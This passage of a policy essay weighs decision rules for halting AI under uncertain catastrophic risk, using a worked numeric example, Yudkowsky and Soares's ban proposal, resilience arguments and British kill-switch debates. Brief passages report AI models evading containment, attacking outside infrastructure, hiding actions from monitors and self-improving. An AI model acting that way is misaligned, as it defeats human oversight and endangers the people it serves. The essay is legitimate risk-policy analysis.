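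The 90-day halt does well on this test. Compared with never halting, it improves the worst case by 795 units and makes the outcome 5 units worse if the systems turn out to be safe. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as one of the cases where this might apply.

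### Ruin that no later gain can offset

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue for strong precaution on different grounds in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They start from a gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing, and so misses any winnings that might have followed. Mathematicians call such an outcome an absorbing barrier.

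Small risks of this kind add up. If each exposure brings ruin with probability *p*, the chance of ruin within *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which approaches 100% as *n* grows. Suppose companies released a new generation of AI every month and each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that one had happened would pass 50% in just under six years and reach 95% in 25. Each release might look like a reasonable gamble on its own, but the same reasoning would justify the next one too.

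The conclusion holds if the risk stays constant. If engineers halved it with every generation, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2%. The argument is therefore most persuasive against a policy of repeatedly accepting the same small risk, and less persuasive against a single decision or a technology that people are quickly making safer.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on repetition. They count the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite gain can make up for even a tiny chance of it. This argument has the same problem with infinite losses as Weitzman's dismal theorem. They also assume that a technology's gains are finite, but if harm is infinite because it lasts forever, a benefit that lasted forever would be infinite too.

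They apply their principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system, and leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It does not cover small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident damages one region and engineers understand the risks fairly well. They argue that it does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control.

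They do not discuss AI, but the distinction applies to it too. A model that one hospital runs on its own computers is a local risk. If most hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same few models, a single fault could affect them all, much as the links between financial firms spread the 2008 crash.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that doubts about a model call for more caution, though people usually treat them as a reason to relax, because greater uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes, including the ruinous ones. Applied to forecasts of AI doom, this is right when the doubt is about how large an effect will be, but doubt about whether the danger exists at all, such as whether AI systems would resist being switched off, should lower the estimated risk.

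Judgements about which technologies call for precaution can age. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that treating genetically modified crops and nuclear power as textbook cases for precaution was "badly out of date".

### The case for a global ban

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, make the best-known case for stopping AI whatever the consequences. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, summarises the book as arguing that nobody can fully specify what AI systems will aim for, because developers grow them through training rather than programming them line by line. On this argument, a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human values would pursue those goals relentlessly and eliminate people who got in its way.

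According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make AI research a crime and to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. Under their proposal, an international coalition would destroy illegal data centres by cyberattack or sabotage. They argue in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, that a treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement because some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway.

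The proposals differ in how much they would stop. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that only an effective treaty "shutting A.I. down" would make the book a success, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty that cites the book as a core motivation, describes the narrower goal of pausing AI development before it reaches superintelligence. Such a pause would not necessarily stop the systems that hospitals and banks use today.

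Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques. Their reasoning is often mistaken for worst-case thinking, but if the prediction is right, comparing expected losses is enough to justify a ban. Critics therefore mostly attack the prediction, as Kraus (2025) does in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

A reader doesn't have to be convinced by the prediction to act on it. If its coming true would mean a loss of 1,000 units, as in the worked example, someone who gave it a 10% chance of being right and thought a ban would work 80% of the time should accept a loss of up to 80 units from the ban. If the loss were 11,800 units, the figure for the death of everyone alive, the limit would be 944 units, more than nine years of world output.

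Maximin would help such a reader less. Sabotaging a nuclear power's data centre to enforce the ban might start a war, so the ban also has a terrible worst case, and the reader would have to judge which of the two worst cases was worse.

### The one percent doctrine

The American government once adopted a simple version of worst-case reasoning. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". The journalist Ron Suskind reported the reply in a 2006 book and read it aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*.

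Taking a 1% chance of disaster seriously is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Cheney's doctrine instead treats the 1% as 100%. In the worked example, a halt ordered now prevents an average loss of 800 units if the danger is real. At a 1% risk, the halt's expected benefit is 8 units, so officials should accept losses of at most 8 units to get it. If they treated the danger as certain, they would accept losses of up to 800 units.

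The difference grows with the number of suspicions. If officials faced 100 such suspicions, on average one would be real. Treating all of them as certain would justify spending up to 80,000 units, or 800 years of world output, for an expected benefit of 800 units. Sunstein makes the same objection to maximin, arguing that a society that pays to prevent every uncertain catastrophe may have nothing left for known hazards, even those with a 90% chance of happening.

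Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, examined the consequences of Cheney's 1% doctrine in the London Review of Books in 2008. Some American officials sincerely believed that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction. They would have put the chance at perhaps one in five, so the doctrine required them to act. The invasion led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, and no such weapons were found. Waldron argues that the same logic would justify torturing a prisoner if there were a slight chance that the prisoner knew where a nuclear bomb was hidden.

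Those cases count against treating a small chance as a certainty, but a government can act on a small chance without treating it as certain. They also show that the doctrine leaves out any estimate of the harm done by the response.

Taleb and colleagues come close to Cheney's wording when they write that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". But their restrictions would have excluded the Iraq war, because a nuclear attack on one city, though horrific, would not threaten humanity as a whole. They also warn against adding a new intervention to prevent a feared harm, since it may create new dangers, and prefer to remove the cause of the threat. Stopping AI systems fits that advice better than invading a country does, though removing something an economy depends on can also be highly disruptive.

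### When the precaution is dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection is that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long safety trials protect patients from bad drugs but keep good ones from people who need them. The expense of a regulation can also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. He cites disputed estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, a halt costing $5 trillion, or roughly 5 units, would cause between 100,000 and 700,000 deaths. The estimates come from ordinary American regulation and may be badly wrong for a halt, but under a strong precautionary principle, officials could not ignore the possibility of such deaths.

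In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that worst-case reasoning can support any position or its opposite. For example, planes may crash if they fly through volcanic ash, but grounding them may make organs for transplant arrive too late. He also objects that this reasoning rewards ignorance, because people act on what they can imagine and neglect what they know. One reader replied that rare events often have no known probabilities, and that a made-up figure can be worse than admitting ignorance. Another pointed to the oil spill then spreading in the Gulf of Mexico, a scenario the industry had dismissed as unthinkable.

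Defenders of precaution reply that a halt killing 700,000 people would be one of the worst policy disasters in history, but the survivors could restart the systems and rebuild, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. Taleb and colleagues use a similar distinction to answer the charge that precaution leads to paralysis. They argue that a person who crosses the road risks one life and does not endanger everybody else.

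Sunstein accepts part of this argument in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He defends precautions against worst cases when the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because people tend to underestimate the expected value of such losses.

The reply about scale fails if a halt could itself be catastrophic. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that stopping AI everywhere would collapse food and power supplies, for a total loss of 1,000 units. This adds only 0.001 units to the expected loss from halting, but it makes the worst case of halting as bad as the worst case of never halting, so maximin favors neither. Maximin would require a halt if the loss from the collapse were 900 units and forbid one if it were 1,100. The decision then depends on comparing two disasters that nobody can measure so precisely.

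Supporters of maximin can answer this objection by ignoring far-fetched outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that several writers have proposed such a limit under different names. Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Gardiner restricts the principle to "realistic" outcomes. If officials disregarded anything less likely than one in 1,000, they would ignore the one-in-a-million collapse but still consider the 1% risk from AI, so maximin would again favour the halt.

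This works, but as Sunstein points out, calling an outcome unrealistic requires some estimate of its probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the worked example, officials who set it at 2% would ignore the danger from AI, while those who set it at 0.5% would accept a loss of hundreds of units to prevent it. And a collapse that is far-fetched today may become realistic as dependence on AI grows, which would weaken the reply.

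### Giving worse outcomes more weight

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle contradicts other reasonable rules of choice. Supporters of the principle objected to his assumption that people can compare any two outcomes. Some outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. For example, officials may have no way to weigh losing human control over the future against relieving a disease.

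*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) shows that the contradiction remains without that assumption, and even if people can't compare all the probabilities. One version of the principle forbids an option that is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe, provided that neither chance is negligible and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. Stewart proves that this version conflicts with the claim that such an option's other advantages make it acceptable in at least one case.

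That result means that anyone who wants strict precaution but also accepts an occasional trade-off cannot reconcile the two by appealing to incommensurability. It does not refute the view, held by Taleb and colleagues, that no advantage could ever compensate for extra risk of ruin.

Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in order. Officials first keep only the options that have the lowest expected loss under at least one believable probability, and then choose the one whose worst expected loss is smallest. Suppose the believable risks run from 0.1% to 5%, and the choice is between halting now and never halting. With the 5-unit halt, each option has the lower expected loss at some risk in that range, so both pass the first step. At a 5% risk, halting has an expected loss of 15 units and never halting has one of 50, so officials should halt. A 50-unit halt has a higher expected loss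 than never halting at every risk below 6.25%, so officials would reject it at the first step, although under plain maximin they would order it. Other philosophers reverse the order and put avoiding catastrophe first.

Buchak's alternative is to keep all the outcomes in the calculation but give the worse ones extra weight. For an option that either loses *L*, with probability *p*, or loses nothing, Buchak's method gives

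weighted loss = *L* × [1 − *r*(1 − *p*)]

where *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected loss. With *r*(*x*) = *x*^2.5, the worst 1% of outcomes gets 2.5% of the weight, and the worse half of all outcomes counts nearly five times as much as the better half. Buchak suspects that this is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

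In the worked example, never halting then has a weighted loss of 24.8 units. Halting leaves a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, with a weighted loss of 5 units, not counting the loss from the halt itself.

| Rule | Most that officials should pay for the halt |
| --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 8 units |
| Buchak's weighting, at its most cautious | about 20 units |
| Maximin, or the one percent doctrine | 800 units |

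The threshold for the 5-unit halt falls from 0.625% to about 0.25%, which is substantially more cautious. A 50-unit halt would still be unjustified at a 1% risk.

Buchak chooses such a cautious attitude for an ethical reason, which is that people deciding for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should take only risks that no reasonable person would refuse. A driver in a carpool needs the passengers' permission to set off with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because the belts were being repaired. In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this concern for worse outcomes is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities, because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to supporters of precaution.

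Buchak developed the argument for climate policy, where people not yet born bear most of the risk and nobody can ask them what they would accept. But many of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are alive now, as are those who would lose their jobs or medical care if a halt proved to be a false alarm, so a government could ask both groups how much risk they would accept. Their answers would probably differ. Waldron criticises Sunstein for giving too little attention to who bears the burden of precaution, and for measuring losses by what people would pay to avoid them, which gives the poor less weight because they have less to spend. The same criticism applies to the 5 units in the worked example, because the total would be the same whether the halt mainly harmed shareholders or hospital patients.

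## Building resilience instead of halting on speculation

A government that distrusts every estimate of the danger from AI can still prepare for it. It can pay for patching software, keep manual backups in hospitals, and train people to repair systems that fail. Policy researchers call this resilience. Its supporters argue that it does more good than stopping AI across the economy, and that people don't have to agree on how likely the danger is before starting.

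### Why slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The best-known statement of this position is the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They describe a future in which AI is normal as the median outcome, but give no probabilities.

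"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the products companies build with them, and people's use of those products. Use spreads slowly even when methods improve quickly. Factories took almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis.

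Those usage figures are old, and AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Narayanan argued in a September 2026 note that even this has not transformed the software industry. Companies release software moderately faster, they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. This is modest evidence that the slow stages will stay slow, since it covers one industry over about a year.

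If AI does harm mainly through use, and use spreads gradually, people should see small failures before large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences downstream, where an attack or error would do damage. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they compare building a model nobody can misuse to building a computer that can't be used for bad things. But a bank's fraud checks can work whichever model the fraudster uses, even a stolen one.

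They also point to the curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part. These included circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when a fixed trigger is met. Such a pause is a very small halt, so supporters of resilience accept some halts but object to drastic interventions based on the fear of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think those interventions would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

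Resilience measures are useful whether or not AI proves dangerous, because hospitals and banks also face ordinary criminals and faults. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that institutions will have to react to effects nobody foresaw, and should not rely on "the false comfort of prediction". A recent example is post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reports that the US government and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to it after advances in code-breaking. Organisations can adopt it without settling how dangerous AI is.

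### Reasons that citizens can accept

Supporters of resilience also have a political objection to halting AI on the basis of a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Unlike someone giving odds on a horse race, a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability estimate has to be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than others.

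Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They doubt that a government could persuade the people who benefit from these models to give them up because of a speculative risk. A halt would be much harder to justify, since it would also take working tools away from hospitals and banks. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify such policies, though they accept that companies may find the estimates helpful in private decisions.

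Leaving the systems running also exposes people to a risk they may not have accepted, and reasonable people can disagree that the systems are safe. A defender of the argument could reply that a state needs a better reason to order something than to allow it. That reply is weaker when the state buys the systems or encourages their use. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

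A legislature could partly satisfy citizens who reject every probability estimate by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a halt. These citizens might still accept a law that lets officials shut down a system after it has hidden its actions from a monitor. The *AI Kill Switch Act* takes roughly this approach, because each order depends on an incident that people can investigate. But such a law cannot authorise a halt before the first incident.

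### Britain's rejection of a kill switch

The British government's objection was more practical. On September 11, the Cabinet Office rejected calls for an emergency shutdown power, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. Members of the House of Lords had called for such a power, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a similar change to a cybersecurity bill. The text, in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency".

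The main argument against a national switch is that it does little if the same systems keep running elsewhere. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a related point about AI law in general in December. He also warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. The government prefers an international agreement. On November 30, Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

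In the worked example, a halt needs a 50% chance of success. The same threshold applies to a country acting alone if it counts only its own losses and its shares of the cost and the catastrophe are proportional to its size. A British halt that left American systems running would probably have far less than a 50% chance of preventing a worldwide catastrophe. It might still stop a failure confined to British data centres, which Sobel's wording would cover. The government's case is therefore weakest for local failures, the kind that supporters of resilience mostly expect.

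In June 2026 Britain lost access to two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the Trump administration blocked foreign access to them. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Two academics at the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommend running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". They also want the government to list the loss of access in national risk registers and to negotiate guarantees with other governments.

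Local copies of an AI system would help in a trade dispute, but much less in a halt, because a copy has the same faults as the original and officials would have to stop it too. The fallback has to be something the halt order doesn't cover, such as older software or staff who still know the manual procedure.

### How resilience changes the halt threshold

Resilience affects several inputs to the decision. Better defences reduce the loss from a missed catastrophe, *L*, which raises the halt threshold. Tighter control of model weights can lengthen the recovery window, making a late halt more likely to work. Fallbacks reduce the cost of the halt, *C*, which lowers the threshold. Each of the last two columns below changes only one number in the worked example.

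| | Original numbers | Catastrophe costs 500 units, not 1,000 | Halt costs 2.5 units, not 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt threshold | 0.625% | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| Expected loss: suspend, test, restart if clear | 4.83 | 3.43 | 3.81 |
| Expected loss: continue, test, halt after a warning | 6.94 | 3.74 | 6.67 |
| Expected loss: full halt now | 7.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| Expected loss: never halt | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

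If resilience halves the loss from the catastrophe (*L*), the assumed risk of 1% is no longer above the threshold, and never halting becomes better than an immediate full halt. Suspending the systems for a test is still the best choice, but by a small margin. If *L* falls below about 410 units, officials should leave the systems running during the test, and if it falls below 150, they should not halt even after a warning.

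Fallbacks that halve the harm of a halt also halve the risk at which halting is worthwhile, and the resulting false alarms do half as much harm. A government that also halved the harm of failing to halt would have the same threshold as before, but would lose much less from halting needlessly or from failing to halt when it should.

Halving the size of the catastrophe is worth 1.4 units to officials who can suspend the systems, but 5 units to officials who have no way to halt them. A country that can't stop foreign systems therefore has more reason than most to pay for resilience.

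Some of the advice in this position is to widen the use of AI, which makes a halt more disruptive unless the fallbacks keep up. Narayanan, for example, tells policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank.

Governments also have to build the defences before they can count on them. The slides describe preparation for catastrophic risks as incomplete but on track. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 publication of the same title quotes them as writing that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important." Until governments spend the money, officials facing an emergency should use the first column of the table.

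### Narayanan's exception for self-improving AI

The May essay responds to a commentator who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but thought cyber and biological risks justified "extraordinary" measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor argued against such measures. Narayanan has since said more explicitly where the framework stops applying.

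In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk posted on July 13, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The September note, written after the summer's rogue AI incidents, argued that people stay in control as long as they have enough points of oversight in the whole process, and that fully autonomous self-improvement is where this "can break". Narayanan called such self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power.

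This is a change of emphasis from the 2025 essay, which rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and held that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects. But a rule against autonomous self-improvement would restrict development, so it is closer to a development pause than to a halt, and it is no reason to switch off systems already in use. Narayanan also still thinks that self-improvement won't necessarily lead to superintelligence, because of bottlenecks in the outside world.

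The exception may matter soon. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, though the September note says agents could overcome these limits in the near future. By November, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) were reporting in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened the idea that companies were very close to recursive self-improvement. Some people expected it by the following summer.

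### Failures that nobody can repair

Resilience works when a failure leaves enough people and equipment intact to repair the damage. Regulators could study the Flash Crash afterward and change the rules, but nobody could do that after human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

In *Stop!* (2026), the investor Geoff Ralston urges companies to stop building more powerful AI, arguing that such systems could multiply into millions of copies and overwhelm any response. He notes that several frontier labs have already reported models getting around the controls meant to isolate them and attacking outside infrastructure. Supporters of resilience can answer that people survived those incidents and can learn from them. But the incidents also show that containment sometimes fails, and a more capable model might do irreversible damage.

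In the worked example, suppose resilience halves the loss from most catastrophes to 500 units but does nothing about extinction, which would be a loss of 11,800 units. At a total risk of 1%, an immediate full halt is again better than never halting if extinction makes up more than about 1.1% of the danger, which is roughly a one in 9,000 chance of extinction. This assumes a halt would work 80% of the time even against a system capable of killing everyone. If it would work only 10% of the time, extinction would have to make up about 13% of the danger for the halt to be better.

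To reject the halt on these numbers, an official has to be confident that unsurvivable outcomes are very unlikely, and a forecast of the median outcome does not justify that confidence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the public still does not have to accept expert belief as a reason. That may be a sound objection to ordering a halt, but it does not change whether people would survive the catastrophe.

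### Power and defence during a halt

A halt can create its own dangers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A halt raises a similar worry if it exempts the government that orders it. Officials would keep tools that companies, journalists and other countries had lost, and might be slow to end the emergency. The American block in June applied only to foreign access, so it was not a halt, but it showed how one government can use control over AI against its allies. An attacker who took over the shutdown mechanism could also use it to do great damage.

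The other worry is that attackers would ignore the order. Criminals with stolen or openly published models could keep running them while security teams that complied lost theirs. This concern doesn't depend on seeing AI as a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but agrees with much of their policy. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

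This is a good argument against a halt that leaves many attackers' systems running, but a weaker one when the suspected danger is in the defenders' own models, because exempting security teams would leave the suspect models running. In the worked example, suppose that attacks would do another 5 units of damage during a 90-day halt, and proportionally less during a shorter one. The total loss from the 90-day halt would then be 10 units, and the risk needed to justify an immediate full halt would double to 1.25%, so a 1% risk would no longer be enough. Suspending the systems for the test would still be the best choice, with an expected loss of 6.85 units, compared with 7.48 for letting them run.

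## Choosing a rule that holds up under many models

In the worked example, the option with the lowest expected loss depends on how likely the danger is. If the risk is below 0.14%, officials should never halt the systems. Between 0.14% and 0.42%, they should leave the systems running, test them, and halt after a warning. Between 0.42% and 3.6%, they should suspend the systems during the test, and above 3.6% they should order the full 90-day halt at once. Officials who believe only that the risk is between 0.01% and 10% could therefore defend any of the four options. Some analysts advise them to choose an option that does tolerably well across the whole range rather than the best one at a single probability.

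### Why some analysts give up a single probability

Economists often begin with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you guess the colour of the ball you draw. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer to bet on black from that urn. People seem to treat ignorance of the odds as a drawback in itself, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

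For public policy, the argument rests more on the danger of a bad guess than on taste. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe the central worry that a policy that is best on an official's best guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. In the worked example, an official who guesses 0.1% will never halt. If the right figure is 10%, never halting has an expected loss of 100 units, compared with 25 for a full halt.

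The philosopher John Broome gives the opposite advice about climate change. He accepts that the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities, but tells policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". He thinks they should still settle on precise probabilities and maximise expected value.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each choice with the best one available in hindsight. Regret here is a measured shortfall, not a feeling. If choice *a* brings a loss *L(a, s)* in state *s*, its regret is

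*R(a, s)* = *L(a, s)* − min over all *b* of *L(b, s)*

and minimax regret selects the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. Used without them, it leads officials in the worked example to choose the full halt. A full halt causes 5 units of regret if the systems are safe and none if the danger is real, whereas suspending for a test causes 80 if the danger is real. Under maximin, officials would also choose the full halt, but they would accept a loss of up to 800 units from it rather than never halt. Under minimax regret they would accept at most 400, because they would also regret a needless halt.

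If officials can at least agree on a range of probabilities, they can apply the same formula to expected losses, treating each probability in the range as a state. They need to check only the two ends of the range, because in this kind of problem the largest regret always occurs at one of them.

| Choice | Regret if the risk is 0.01% | Regret if the risk is 10% | Largest regret, range up to 10% | Largest regret, range up to 5% |
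| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never halt | 0 | 75 | 75 | 35 |
| Continue, test, halt after a warning | 0.5 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 17.7 |
| Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear | 1.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Full halt now | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With a range of 0.01% to 10%, the full halt narrowly wins. If officials lower the highest figure they are willing to take seriously to 5%, suspension wins easily, even though nobody has learned anything new about the most likely risk.

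| Highest risk in the range (lowest is 0.01%) | Choice under minimax regret |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.27% | Never halt |
| 0.27% to 0.95% | Continue, test, halt after a warning |
| 0.95% to 9.6% | Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear |
| Above 9.6% | Full halt now |

The rule moves the dispute from the probability to the range. This helps somewhat, because people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5% may both accept a range that runs up to 5%, and they can then agree to suspend. But the rule also gives anyone who wants a full halt a reason to insist on a high upper end, and it gives an AI company a reason to insist on a low one.

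Climate researchers have used the rule where they disagree more about model structure than about parameter values. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 published model structures. The researchers average over uncertain parameters within each structure and apply minimax regret only across structures. They conclude that a robust policy cuts emissions faster. Officials deciding whether to halt AI would have to invent most of their models, because there are not 100 published models of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

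### Maxmin expected utility and smooth ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler, two economists, worked out in 1989 what a consistent dislike of unknown odds would look like. Their decision-maker has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of one, and values an option *f* at

min over all *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

where *u* is utility and E*ₚ* is the average under *P*. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest value. This explains Ellsberg's bets. If the unknown urn might contain no red balls, the lowest expected payoff from betting on red is zero, and the same is true of black.

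They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses in this way. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking every pair of options consistently, but two are distinctive. The first is that someone indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can hedge against the unknown odds. The second is that mixing both gambles with the same sure thing doesn't change which one the person prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of the second condition covers mixtures with any gamble, and relaxing it allows for ambiguity aversion.

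Every option in the worked example gets worse as the risk rises, so officials following maxmin expected utility would act as if the risk were at the top of its range. They would order the full halt if the top were 10% or 5%, and would suspend only if it were below 3.6%. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods for climate economics, describes choices based on the worst case as often too conservative and presents minimax regret as an alternative.

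Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji offered a gentler rule in 2005, known as smooth ambiguity aversion. Officials give each model *m* a weight *w*ₘ, calculate the expected loss under each model, and then exaggerate the large losses before averaging:

score of *a* = sum over all *m* of *w*ₘ × *ψ*(expected loss of *a* under *m*)

The function *ψ* curves upward, and the rule chooses the option with the lowest score. If *ψ* were a straight line, the score would be ordinary expected loss. The more sharply *ψ* curves, the closer the score comes to depending only on the worst model.

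Suppose officials give 90% of the weight to a model in which the risk is 0.01%, and 10% to a model in which it is 10%. The average risk is about 1%, and by expected loss they should suspend. If they square each model's expected loss before averaging, the full halt scores 85 and suspension 95, where lower is better, so they should order the full halt. If they instead raise each loss to the power 1.5, which penalizes large losses less than squaring does, suspension is still better, scoring 19 to the full halt's 23.

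This rule uses all the models, not just the extremes, but officials have to supply a weight for each. Savage had already objected to such schemes, arguing that anyone who assigns weights to several probabilities also has a single probability, their weighted average, which here is 1%. A supporter of the rule can accept this and still treat a 1% averaged from two conflicting models differently from a 1% based on long records.

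### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making around 2000 for problems with too many unknowns to list by hand. Using this method, analysts start with several candidate policies, simulate each one in many possible futures on a computer, and look for the conditions under which it fails.

Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this method with a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They built a simulated economy of varied energy users and compared a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, and a search program selected 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full set. They then identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy's regret as those five varied.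 The combined policy did better than the tax alone if users differed in their preferences and either the new technologies got cheaper with scale or people learned something by adopting them. In the last step of the method, analysts search the full set of possibilities for counterexamples and revise the policies if they find any.

Officials planning for a halt could do the same with every number in the worked example. At a 1% risk, the earlier calculations showed that suspending for a test is the wrong choice if a late halt would work more than 63% of the time or if restarting would add more than 2.4 units of loss. Officials using robust decision making would direct research toward those two quantities, or toward a version of the suspension that is easier to reverse. This may be the method's greatest practical use, since officials can investigate the loss from restarting a hospital's systems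 much more easily than the probability of doom.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this approach for governing frontier AI. It argues that existing work concentrates on prevention, and that companies' safety policies control decisions inside one organisation but adapt poorly to shocks that affect many organisations at once. An economy-wide halt would be a response to such a shock.

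### Robust satisficing

Lempert's group defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, but does not specify how small. In Mogensen and Thorstad's more exact version, officials set a standard of acceptable performance, then choose the option that meets it under the largest set of believable probabilities. Philosophers call this satisficing, because officials aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

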